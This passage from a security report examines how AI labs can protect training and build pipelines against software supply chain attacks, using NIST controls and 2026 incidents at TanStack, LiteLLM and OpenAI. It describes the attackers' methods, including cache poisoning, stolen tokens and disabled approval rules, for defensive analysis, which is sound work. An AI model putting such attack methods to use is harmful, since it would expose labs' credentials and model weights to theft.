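| 30 days | 0.05% |
| 1 day | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 33% |
| 20 minutes | 100% |

If the same job runs every day for 30 days, a daily inventory has a 34 percent chance of recording it at least once. But if the malicious version was available for only three hours, the lab may have run the job with that version only once, and the chance of recording that run is lower.

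The calculation also assumes that the build and inventory times are independent. If the build runs at 2 a.m. and the inventory at 4 a.m., the inventory never records the job. Boyens and colleagues recommend less predictable collection times, so that an insider can't work around them. Random timing would raise the daily chance of recording the job from zero to 1.4 percent, which isn't enough.

A daily inventory would include a training run that lasts for weeks but could miss a short build job. These jobs often hold credentials for changing the lab's code or writing to the storage that training jobs read, and a malicious package can copy such a credential in seconds. An SBOM of the finished library may not list that package either, because a build tool can run during the job and leave nothing in the library.

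An install log avoids this problem by recording each package when it arrives. This also satisfies CM-8(1), which requires an inventory update as part of every installation. A few lines might look like this:

| Time | Job | Package | File hash | Why it was installed | Credentials in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:09 | build-7731 | pandas 2.3.1 | a71c03fe... | Project file | Code-hosting token |
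| 14:02:13 | build-7731 | six 1.17.0 | 4721f391... | Needed by python-dateutil | Code-hosting token |
| 16:40:52 | eval-0219 | six 1.17.0 | 4721f391... | Needed by python-dateutil | Read access to the weights |

If this file for the six package turned out to be malicious, one search would find both jobs. The lab would replace the code-hosting token and check for changes made with it. It would treat the evaluation job as a possible theft of the weights and examine its network traffic first. A daily inventory would probably have missed both jobs, and an SBOM of the build's output would not have shown which credentials were at risk.

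Pip, the standard Python installer, can report most of these details, but not the job or its credentials. A malicious package could alter a log on the machine where it runs, so a lab should also record downloads on its internal copy of the package registry. Each job needs its own login to that registry to identify its downloads, because a network address may belong to a different machine an hour later.

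Install logs can also miss components. A job that starts from a ready-made container image may install nothing, so the lab also has to log the image's hash and keep an SBOM for it. Code that a researcher pastes into a project never passes through an installer. A script can also download a program directly from the internet, unless the lab blocks outside connections from its jobs.

The lab also has to keep the logs long enough to investigate a compromise that is discovered late. The malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for nearly two months, so a lab that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of the earliest installations before anyone found the code.

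## What do provenance checks prove, and what do they miss?

An install log records which packages have already reached a lab's jobs. To reject a malicious package before it runs, a lab relies mostly on provenance checks, which test where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The four common checks use hashes, signatures, build attestations and trusted publishing. A check can work as designed and still let a malicious file through, as when the SolarWinds backdoor arrived with a valid signature. The same thing happened with the newer checks in two attacks in 2026.

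### Four checks on one package

Suppose a training job needs version 1.17.0 of the Python package six. The lab's lock file records the SHA-256 hash of the expected file, and the installer stops if the downloaded file's hash is different. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the lab has the same file whose hash was recorded earlier, but not that the file is safe.

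PyPI (2026) recommends lock files with hashes to anyone who builds an application from its packages, and warns that the common command `pip freeze` records names and versions but not hashes. A lock file made before an attack keeps the lab on the clean version. But if an engineer updates the lock file during the attack, it records the malicious file's hash, and every later check on that file passes. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that the malicious version of the LiteLLM package in a March 2026 attack was a real PyPI upload, so its hashes were valid.

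A signature adds an identity to the file's hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the private key signed this exact file. The lab has to trust that only the publisher holds that key, and that the public key it uses belongs to the publisher.

Users can easily get the public key from the wrong place. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images so that users could check who had made them. Its instructions had users fetch the public key from LiteLLM's own GitHub repository, at the tag of the release they were checking. An intruder who controlled the repository could have replaced the key and signed a malicious image to match, and the image would have passed the check. Users who had kept the key from an earlier release would have noticed the change.

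Sigstore, an open-source project, lets publishers sign without storing a private key at all. For a package built on GitHub, it works roughly like this:

1. GitHub gives the build job a short-lived identity token that names the repository and the workflow, the automated script that runs the job.
2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
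3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the workflow.
4. The job signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. The job discards the private key.

An attacker can't steal a key that no longer exists, but anyone who can run code inside the job may be able to use the job's identity token until the job ends.

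A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. It lists the file's hash, the build platform, the source repository and the workflow. The main specification for these statements is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard now at version 1.2. SLSA grades builds by how hard the statement is to fake. At Build Level 1, a statement exists, but anyone might have written it. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the statement. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing credentials out of the build's reach.

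For six, the lab would check that the attestation names the project's real repository and release workflow. A lab that checked only for a valid attestation would accept a file that a stranger built in their own repository.

The fourth check happens at the registry. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may upload a package. The workflow presents its identity token, and PyPI returns a short-lived upload credential. The maintainer no longer needs a long-lived upload token, which a thief could use from anywhere. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* described trusted publishing as eliminating the attack vector used against LiteLLM in March. That description is fair for attacks that use a stolen upload token, but PyPI still relies on the workflow to run only what the maintainers intend.

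| Check | What a pass establishes | What the lab takes on trust | Closest NIST controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one recorded earlier | The earlier file was clean | SI-7 |
| Signature | Someone with the key or identity signed this file | Only the publisher controls the key or identity | SI-7(15), SR-4(3) |
| Build attestation | A named workflow on a named platform produced the file | The platform, and everything that ran inside the build | SR-4(3), part of SR-4(4) |
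| Trusted publishing | The registered workflow uploaded the file | The registry, and whoever can change or run the workflow | SR-4(3), in part |

### How far the NIST controls reach

SI-7 requires an organization to use integrity tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software, firmware and information the organization specifies. A hash check is the simplest way to detect such changes. A signature provides the kind of evidence that SI-7(15) requires before installation.

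Under SR-4(3), each organization specifies how it checks that a component is genuine and unaltered. If a lab wrote "verify the publisher's build attestation", an assessor could confirm that the lab does so. But "genuine" could mean that the file came from the project's systems or that the project meant to release it, and "unaltered" depends on the point from which changes are counted. An attestation can rule out changes after the build, but it provides much less evidence about changes made before or during it.

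SR-4(4) requires more than a provenance check, because a lab can't analyze a package's composition without opening it and comparing its contents with the source code. SR-11 is meant to keep out counterfeits. That term fits an impostor package with a misspelled name, but it is a poor fit for a malicious file that the real project's release system publishes under the real name.

PyPI accepts attestations but does not require them, so a lab that rejected every package without one would block some of its own training software. The lab could instead require an attestation from any package whose earlier versions had one. If a thief then used a stolen password to upload a new version without an attestation, the rule would flag it. The lab could count how many of its packages the rule covers from its lock file.

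### Signatures on models

Publishers can sign models with the same methods. A model is usually a folder of large files, so the signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A valid signature shows that the weights, the settings and any loading code have not changed since they were signed. A lab that downloads an open model can use the signature to detect a file swapped on a mirror or in storage.

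The signature gives no information about the training data, and a model that learned a planted behavior during training gets the same valid signature as a clean one. Model-loading code that steals credentials also passes the signature check if the publisher signed the folder with that code in it.

A lab can sign its model weights when training ends and verify the signature before each deployment, which would reveal whether an intruder had replaced or edited the weights. Signing does not prevent theft, because a stolen copy runs just as well and its signature remains valid.

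### TanStack: correct attestations on 84 malicious packages

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its npm packages. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the model developer Mistral AI. According to LiteLLM, which checked whether it was affected, one was a version of Mistral's official Python package.

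SLSA (2026) explained how the attack worked in a reply to press reports about the attestations. One of TanStack's workflows used the project's own permissions to run code that outsiders had proposed. The attackers used this to plant altered files in a shared cache, which later builds reuse to save time. When the real release workflow next ran, it loaded those files, and the attackers' code ran inside the release job. That code took the job's identity token and published the packages without going through the workflow's publishing step.

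All the packages had valid attestations, which correctly named a GitHub-hosted build machine, the repository TanStack/router and the release workflow on the main branch. A lab that compared these details with the values it expected would have found that they all matched.

The attestations correctly recorded that TanStack's own release workflow, running on GitHub's machines, had produced the packages. TanStack's maintainers had not meant to release them, but the attestations did not cover intent. A lab that treats an attestation as permission to install is therefore assuming that the maintainers intended the release.

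### LiteLLM: an official release that nobody at the company made

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. On October 21, 2026, its release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), starts five months earlier with a configuration file.

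On May 27, somebody committed a file to a public repository. It contained the master key to a platform that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. An attacker used it to enter the platform 136 days later, on October 10. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and nobody had limited what the token could do. The attacker went on to steal the tokens of two engineers.

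The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM's source code from a different repository. The release repository's strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. The new source was a repository under the name Berri-AI, while LiteLLM's real one is under BerriAI, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

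As another safeguard, an engineer normally starts each release and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could release more often, and any engineer could now approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start this release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, though that would have left more conspicuous traces in the logs.

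The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The container images stayed up for almost another hour. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 475 a minute over the 103 minutes on PyPI. Automated builds account for many downloads of any popular package, so the number of affected organizations is likely much smaller.

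The malware collected credentials and ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon cloud credentials to check which AI models the accounts could use. Martin reported on October 26 that no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. The attacker seems to have wanted free use of models, but on a lab's machine the same malware could have stolen a login to the storage that holds the weights.

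LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. That was true, but here too the maintainers had not meant to release it. The code also did not come from LiteLLM's repository, and the release was not approved by two people, though users might reasonably have assumed otherwise.

| Claim | TanStack, May 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own release system published the file | True | True |
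| The build used only the project's own source code | False, the cache contained the attackers' files | False, the source was a lookalike repository |
| The project's approval rules worked as intended | False, the attackers bypassed the publishing step | False, one attacker used two engineers' tokens |
| The maintainers meant to release it | False | False |

An attestation might not have revealed the lookalike repository. On GitHub, attestations normally name the repository whose workflow ran, which here would have been LiteLLM's genuine release repository. A lab would have seen where the workflow fetched its source only if the attestation recorded it and the lab's policy included a check for it.

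LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and moved in November to keyless signing, the Sigstore method that uses no stored key. Keyless signing protects against a thief who copies the key, but the October attacker did not need to copy it. A hijacked release system would still have received its temporary certificate in the normal way.

### What provenance still stops

According to SLSA, these cases show the limits of provenance but don't make it useless. An attacker can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository by registering an impostor package, or by stealing only an upload password and publishing from another machine. Earlier SLSA guidance also lists changes to the code after it leaves source control, and uploads that the expected build system didn't make. A lab can block these common attacks automatically by comparing attestations with expected values.

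The project also disputes several reports' description of the TanStack packages as Build Level 3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 prohibits a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack broke all three rules, so a platform that enforced them would have stopped it. The argument is convincing for TanStack, since the specification named cache poisoning as a threat that Level 3 addresses. It also means a lab can't tell a package's level from a valid signature and has to find out how the build platform works.

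Level 3 would have done much less for LiteLLM, because an isolated build machine would still have built the malicious source that the release system gave it. GitHub's route to Level 3 has a related weakness. Developers call a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so trust moves from each developer to whoever controls it. If that is the same organization whose owner has lost a token, the attacker may be able to change the workflow too.

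### Which stricter policies would have flagged the releases

SLSA's authors describe an attestation as evidence, and leave it to the user's policy to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The results for the two attacks differ a good deal by policy:

| Policy | TanStack | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Require the expected repository and workflow | Passes | Probably passes |
| Reject packages from workflow runs that failed | Flags | No sign that it would |
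| Require proof that the source went through review | Probably passes | Probably flags, if it covers the release repository |
| Compare the package with the project's public source | Probably flags | Flags |
| Install only from an independent rebuild | Avoids | Avoids, if the rebuilder uses the real repository |

Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test step caught a problem after the attackers' code had already published. SLSA estimates that an alert on any package from a failed run would have caught them within minutes. Standard tools for checking SLSA attestations don't check whether the run failed. Such an alert is also easy to evade, since an attacker can try to let the run succeed. At LiteLLM, the attacker deleted the records of the release runs about 15 minutes after publishing. A lab could also treat a missing run record as a warning, but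 in that case it would have seen one only if it checked after the deletion.

The Source Track in SLSA version 1.2 provides proof of review by recording whether a repository's protection rules were active when a change went in, whether the change met the review requirements, and who was involved. At LiteLLM, the release repository's protection rules were active until the attacker turned them off, so a check for continuous protection could have detected that change. Stolen accounts might have been enough to pass a check that only counted approvals. The TanStack attackers never merged their code, so the source record would have shown nothing wrong.

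Comparing a package with its public source is the check closest to what SR-4(4) describes. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) made this comparison on the day of the attack. The release did not match the tag that was supposed to mark its source code, and the project's settings at that tag gave a different version number, 1.108.0. The release most closely matched a later commit, but it also had five edited files and a folder that appears in no public commit.

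Four of those five edits were harmless, however, and also appear in legitimate LiteLLM releases. A lab that insisted on an exact match would have rejected clean versions for months and probably switched the rule off before October. It would instead have to learn each project's usual differences and look only at new ones. It would also have to check the ready-to-install packages that PyPI offered alongside the source archive, because the malicious files were in those packages and not in the archive. The only trace of the attack in the source archive was one added line in the build settings.

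An independent rebuilder avoids much of this work by building packages from public source on its own machines, which don't share the original project's cache or credentials. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same file, anyone can compare the rebuilder's copy with the official one and investigate any difference. Rebuilding would have been a strong defense against both attacks, but it is expensive, and a lab can't use it for everything. For example, nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild its closed CUDA libraries.

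SLSA acknowledges that few organizations can recheck every attestation for every dependency. It suggests that a trusted verifier do this once and publish a signed summary for others to check instead. A lab could run its own verifier in front of its internal copy of the registry and let training jobs install only approved packages. An attacker who stole the credentials for signing approvals could then send a malicious package to every training job at once.

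## What do program-level requirements add to provenance checks?

A provenance check protects only the machines that run it, so someone has to decide which machines need it, set a deadline and confirm that it was installed. In two incidents at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, that work mattered more than the quality of any check.

### OpenAI's two incidents

On March 31, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. An automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate that marks ChatGPT Desktop and several other programs as OpenAI's own, and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's screening of Mac software. Anyone who stole both could have passed off another program as ChatGPT.

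OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, because of when it ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update. It traced the incident to two faults in the workflow's settings. The workflow identified an outside component by a floating tag, which the component's owner can move to new code, instead of by the hash of one fixed version. It also lacked `minimumReleaseAge`, a setting that delays the use of new releases.

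OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that after the Axios incident, the company sped up its phased rollout of better protection for credentials in its build systems, cooldown settings for package installers, and software to check the provenance of new packages. On May 11, 41 days after that incident, malware from the TanStack attack infected two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings.

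The malware stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could read. Those repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's applications, so the company replaced its certificates again. Mac users who had updated by May 8 had to update again by June 12. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials. If one of those repositories had held a login to the weight storage, the same malware could have stolen that login.

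The provenance software might not have helped on the two devices, because the TanStack packages had valid attestations. OpenAI credits the new installer settings, which would have blocked a newly published package. This cooldown checks a package's age, not its origin, and someone has to choose the minimum age and apply the setting to every machine.

### What SR-1, SR-2 and SR-3 require

Program-level requirements make someone responsible, which provenance checks on packages cannot do. SR-1 requires the organization to designate an official to manage its supply chain policy. In a lab, one team usually runs the build systems and another manages employees' laptops, so without a common owner, a rollout can be finished on the build systems but not the laptops, or the reverse.

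SR-2 requires a plan that begins at the research stage, which suits AI labs because much of their risk is there. A researcher tries out new packages on a laptop months before any product depends on them, and that laptop may have access to code that handles the weights. A plan that covered only the lab's products could leave out these laptops.

SR-2(1) adds a supply chain risk management team, and NIST suggests including members from IT, security, contracting, legal and the business side, among others. A cooldown shows why so many groups might be involved. IT staff change the settings, researchers complain when an installation fails, security staff grant exceptions, and lawyers and support staff deal with customers if the developer has to revoke a certificate.

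SR-3(a) requires a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in the supply chain, in coordination with people the organization names. After the Axios incident, OpenAI knew of one weakness in its signing workflow, the missing cooldown. Under a good process, it would look for the same weakness elsewhere and trace the certificates to every place that stored them, including the repositories that the two employees could read.

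SR-3(c) requires an organization to document the protective measures it has selected and implemented, but not how many machines have them. A lab could truthfully record "release cooldown, implemented" when only a third of its laptops had the setting. To get that count, the lab would need CM-6, which requires an organization to implement its chosen configuration settings and monitor changes to them. For deadlines, it would need CA-5, which requires a plan of action and milestones for correcting known weaknesses. Both controls are in every NIST baseline, but a lab that picked only the SR family would not have them.

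### What a rollout plan might have changed

Suppose a lab in OpenAI's position had kept this record, with invented numbers, on May 10:

| Group of machines | Total | With the cooldown | Deadline | What malware there could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and signing jobs | 60 | 60 | April 14 | Signing certificates |
| Laptops that can read repositories containing credentials | 400 | 310 | April 24 | Signing certificates, stored credentials |
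| Other engineering laptops | 2,540 | 830 | May 29 | Ordinary project code |

The rollout is 40 percent complete across all 3,000 machines, which sounds reasonable for the sixth week of a change that can break people's work. The second row is more alarming because it shows that 90 laptops that can reach signing certificates are more than two weeks overdue. The lab could block these laptops from those repositories until they have the new settings.

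A plan like this might well have prevented the May incident. The two employees' access to certificates would have given their devices priority, and a deadline of two or three weeks would have fallen before May 11. But OpenAI has not published its deadlines or said how many devices had the settings, so it may have had such a plan, with two devices behind schedule. Deadlines also need enforcement, most reliably by technical means, such as a code host that refuses connections from devices without the required settings.

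The Axios incident is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that it "accelerated" the deployment of its controls afterwards, which suggests that it had already planned or begun some of them. pnpm, which installs npm packages, had offered a cooldown setting since September 2025. An earlier deadline might therefore have prevented both incidents, but that is easier to say in hindsight, because in March the cooldown was one of many sensible measures that needed engineers' time.

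A plan would not have removed the certificates from the repositories unless somebody had looked for them. Removing them was arguably the more valuable fix, because it limits the loss from any malware on an employee's machine, including malware in a package old enough to pass a cooldown.

A lab can reduce the need for a device-by-device rollout by making its internal copy of the registry enforce the wait and blocking its machines from reaching npm and PyPI directly. It then has to change the setting in only one place, but it still needs a list of the machines that can get around the block, such as a laptop on an employee's home network.

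### Release cooldowns as a policy

A cooldown takes very little work to write. This is a three-day version for pnpm, with one exception:

```yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 4320
minimumReleaseAgeExclude:
  - react-server-dom-webpack@19.2.1
```

The first line makes pnpm ignore any version less than 4,320 minutes old. The exception allows one exact version of one package immediately.

The malicious LiteLLM release in October was on PyPI for 103 minutes, so a three-day wait would have been about 40 times as long as necessary. A 14-day wait would have stopped none of the incidents described here that a three-day wait would have let in, because the malicious code in event-stream and in SolarWinds's Orion stayed hidden for much longer than any practical wait. These are only a handful of cases, though, and a lab might still want a longer wait for packages that run next to its model weights.

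A three-day cooldown before installing new packages gives security companies time to scan them for malware. Some engineers object that nobody will discover the malware if everyone waits, but these companies scan new uploads automatically, whether or not anyone installs them. The cooldown doesn't protect against malicious code that they fail to recognize.

The more serious drawback is that patches arrive late. React2Shell, the flaw that the exempted version above corrects, let attackers run their own code on web servers that used certain features of React, a popular JavaScript library. It became public on December 3, 2025, and Amazon reported that Chinese groups were trying to exploit it within hours. A company that waited three days to install the fix on its public servers would have left them open to attack for most of that time. Attackers probably did not slow down in 2026, when AI models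 were getting better at finding flaws and writing attacks.

A flaw is much less urgent if attackers can't reach it. A training job that accepts no outside connections and opens no untrusted files can usually wait three days for a patch, but a public API server often can't. OpenAI's signing workflow was well suited to a cooldown on new packages because it had valuable credentials and, as a build job, probably little need for a package that was a few hours old.

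A lab can therefore apply the cooldown everywhere and grant exceptions for urgent fixes. An attacker could label a malicious release as a security patch, so the lab could require a published advisory from someone other than the package's maintainers and a second engineer's approval, and limit each exception to the exact version, as in the settings above.

NIST's catalog can lead a lab to set conflicting rules for installing software. SI-2, on correcting flaws, requires an organization to install security updates within a period that it chooses. If the lab sets a 24-hour deadline for critical flaws under SI-2 and a three-day wait for new packages under SR-3(b), a team with a critical patch will violate one or the other. An engineer cannot resolve this conflict alone. The lab needs an official who can set both periods and decide which takes priority, a role that SR-1 provides for and package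 checks do not.

### Which controls would have helped in which incident

The next table covers the main incidents so far. "Prevented" means the control would probably have kept the harm from reaching the organization that depended on the supplier or package. "Shortened" means the organization would have contained the harm sooner. Both are judgments made in hindsight. The attestation column applies to organizations that were installing a new version, because those pinned to an older version would not have received the malicious code.

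| Incident | Attestation check (SR-4(3)) | Three-day cooldown (SR-3(b)) | Inventory and install log (CM-8) | Supplier terms and monitoring (SR-6, SR-8, PS-7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | No effect | No effect | Shortened | No effect |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No effect | No effect | Shortened | Probably no effect |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | No effect | Lengthened, without an exception | Shortened | Shortened |
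| Okta, 2022 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Shortened |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Shortened |
| LiteLLM, March 2026, including Mercor | Possibly prevented | Probably prevented | Shortened | Shortened for Mercor's customers |
| Axios at OpenAI, March 2026 | Possibly prevented | Prevented | Shortened | No effect |
| Outside use of Mythos, April 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Possibly shortened |
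| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | No effect | Prevented | Shortened | No effect |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Probably no effect | Prevented | Shortened | No effect |

The attestation check does poorly partly because of which attacks are in the table. It can stop an attacker who has only a stolen upload password, but the attacks it stops don't make the news. The cooldown's good record also comes from a biased sample. The malicious packages of 2026 became famous because they spread to thousands of machines and researchers caught them quickly. Malware that activated only inside one lab's training cluster could easily go undetected for longer than the three-day cooldown.

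The install log shortens every incident that came through software, including those that no other control in the table addresses, but it doesn't prevent any. Supplier terms help where software checks are irrelevant.

SR-2 has no column because a plan does not stop attacks by itself. The plan affects whether the measures in the other columns are on the right machines when an attack comes. At OpenAI in May, the cooldown would have worked, but two devices did not have it.

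### Programs that exist on paper

No public audit shows how well AI labs carry out supply chain programs. The best evidence comes from federal agencies, which have had to follow NIST's guidance for years and whose auditors publish their findings. Agencies have older systems and tighter budgets than a frontier lab, so they may perform worse than a lab would.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, made the widest comparison. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) compared 23 civilian agencies with seven practices from NIST guidance. The last column below adds the closest current control:

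| Practice | Full | Partial | None | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 | SR-1, SR-2(1) |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 | PM-30 |
| A way to identify and document the supply chain | 3 | 1 | 19 | SR-13 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 | RA-3(1) |
| Reviews of suppliers before buying | 6 | 0 | 17 | SR-6 |
| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 | SR-5 |
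| Procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised products | 3 | 0 | 20 | SR-11 |

Fourteen agencies had implemented none of the seven practices. Their most common explanation was a lack of federal guidance, although NIST had published its first supply chain guide in 2015 and OMB had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. GAO compared agencies' policies, procedures and other documents with its criteria, so an agency could get full credit for a procedure that nobody used. Even these low figures therefore probably overstate what agencies were doing in practice.

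GAO made 145 recommendations. By May 2021, six agencies had sent updates and none had fully carried out the recommendations, according to HSToday's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*. The Defense Department did better in a later review, GAO's *Information and Communications Technology* (2023), which found that it had fully implemented four of the seven practices and partially implemented the rest. The department finished its strategy in July 2024, but GAO's page still lists the recommendations on supplier reviews and counterfeit detection as open, with target dates that passed in 2025. GAO also reports that the department was still setting up a cross-functional team to share supply chain information, with completion due in June 2026.

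Audits published in 2026 show similar gaps at individual agencies. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026) notes progress but finds that the department had no accurate inventory of its critical software and did not always assess technology purchases, including those from vendors with foreign ownership. FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA's information security program* reports that the Small Business Administration's supply chain procedures did not specify what evidence a review needed or how to document it, and that staff left reviews of outside systems incomplete.

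The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the clearest case because its auditors followed the SR family from publication to use. NIST finished the fifth revision of its catalog in 2020, and federal policy gave agencies a year to adopt it, so the EPA's system security plans should have included the new controls by December 2021. The agency's chief information officer ordered the change in November 2023, and the vendor of its compliance software added the controls by March 2025. In July 2025, more than three and a half years after the deadline, the EPA had still not finished updating the plans, so it could not track which systems needed which controls. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) nevertheless rated the agency's whole security program at Level 4 of 5, which OMB considers effective, and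 the supply chain part at Level 3, "consistently implemented".

Agencies have the same trouble with other security programs. GAO reported in November that most large agencies had complete plans for zero trust, a design in which a system verifies every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. Only five had implemented the guidance (Bracken, 2026, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*). Deadlines don't necessarily help. Starks (2026) reported in September, in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, that more than three-quarters of civilian agencies had missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services. The inspector general pointed out that CISA has no power to make them comply.

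Inventories also take a long time. Agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked devices, such as building sensors and laboratory equipment. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that two years later, 15 of 22 agencies had a list, 11 were maintaining theirs, and only 7 met every requirement. Agencies blamed technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

Some agencies dispute the auditors' assessments. According to FedScoop, the Department of Veterans Affairs told its auditors that an audit captures one moment, while the department manages security continuously. That is a fair point about any yearly review, but the department also cited completing its supply chain strategy in fiscal 2025 as an achievement.

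Agencies did better with a narrower task. A 2018 law bans them from buying telecommunications equipment from certain companies linked to China, and GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) found that all six agencies it reviewed had searched for such equipment. Four reported none on their networks, while the Defense Department found three instances and blocked them from outside access. The searches could have missed equipment, since network scans may miss classified networks and manufacturers won't always reveal whose parts they use. But a named list of forbidden products gave staff something definite to look for. A lab could likewise check "No version less than three days old on any machine that can read the weights" far more easily than "manage the risk of open-source software".

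### How assessors test SR-2 and SR-3

NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into statements that an assessor marks as satisfied or not. The assessor can examine documents, interview staff and test what the organization does. The assessor also chooses how thorough to be.

For SR-2, the assessor determines whether the organization has a plan that covers each stage from research and development to disposal, updates it as often as it promised, and protects it from disclosure and tampering. The assessor does not have to check whether the measures in the plan have been applied to the machines. *SR*, an online copy of the control family with NIST's assessment questions, lists the policy, the procedures and the system's security and privacy plans among the documents to examine for SR-1.

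SR-3 gives an assessor more to check, including whether the organization employs the protective measures it wrote into the blank in SR-3(b). An assessor could accept a policy document and an interview as proof. A more demanding one could ask for the current settings of every laptop, or pick some laptops and try to install a package released an hour earlier.

The EPA's auditors ran this kind of test on a different control, a tool meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the agency by email. They sent four emails containing made-up personal and financial details to an outside address, and three got through. The tool stopped only the one with obviously fake numbers, such as a credit card number made entirely of 1s. The EPA Office of Inspector General still rated that part of the program Level 4, and the rating alone would not have revealed the problem.

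A lab could test its cooldown the same way, but a small sample would reliably reveal only large gaps. If 10 percent of laptops lacked the setting, a random sample of 30 would include at least one 96 percent of the time. If only two laptops out of 5,000 lacked it, a sample of the same size would include one about 1 percent of the time. OpenAI lost its signing certificates because of two unprotected devices, so a lab would have to check every machine that can reach something valuable.

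## Where do open-source machine learning dependencies defeat the controls?

Much of the SR family depends on suppliers' cooperation. A lab reviews a supplier, writes terms into a contract and expects the supplier to warn it if something goes wrong. But most of the software in a training job comes from open-source developers who have no such agreement with the lab.

### The missing supplier

SR-5 requires an organization to reduce risk through its buying methods and contract terms. When a training job installs the Python package six, the only terms are those of its license, which lets anyone use the code but protects the maintainer by providing it "as is" and without a warranty.

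SR-3(3) passes a main contractor's requirements to its subcontractors, but this doesn't cover open-source maintainers. A labelling firm can hold the staffing agency it pays to those requirements, but not the maintainers of the free software on its servers, who aren't its subcontractors and may not know the firm exists.

SR-8 depends on notification agreements, which under SP 800-161 suppliers should at minimum make with the parties behind a critical product or service. An open-source project could not keep such an agreement with all its users, because maintainers can't see from package registries who has installed their software. The project can only publish a warning and hope that its users see it.

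SR-6 calls for supplier reviews, but open-source packages often have no organization to review. Six of the packages list one author in their metadata. LiteLLM is a company with a security director, but it has little reason to answer a questionnaire from a lab that pays it nothing. The lab can review the project instead, which is easier in some ways because few commercial vendors show their customers as much as LiteLLM does. It has published 17 posts under its incident-report tag, several of which explain its own mistakes in detail, and much of its build setup is in a public repository.

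SR-13, the supplier inventory, omits anything the lab didn't buy, but Boyens and colleagues let each organization define "tier-one supplier" for itself. A lab could include any project whose code runs alongside its model weights and write "no contract" in the contract field. The lab would then have a list of people to watch, though none of them would have made any commitment to it.

Many maintainers object to being called suppliers. In his 2022 essay *I am not a supplier*, open-source developer Thomas Depierre says he publishes code for free under a license that promises nothing, and has no business relationship with the companies that use it. He argues that companies that want someone to take on a supplier's obligations should pay for that.

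The usual answer is to put the duty on the software's user. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 largely exempts people who publish free software outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells must exercise due diligence over it. The controls in SP 800-53 have the same effect because they apply to whoever runs the system.

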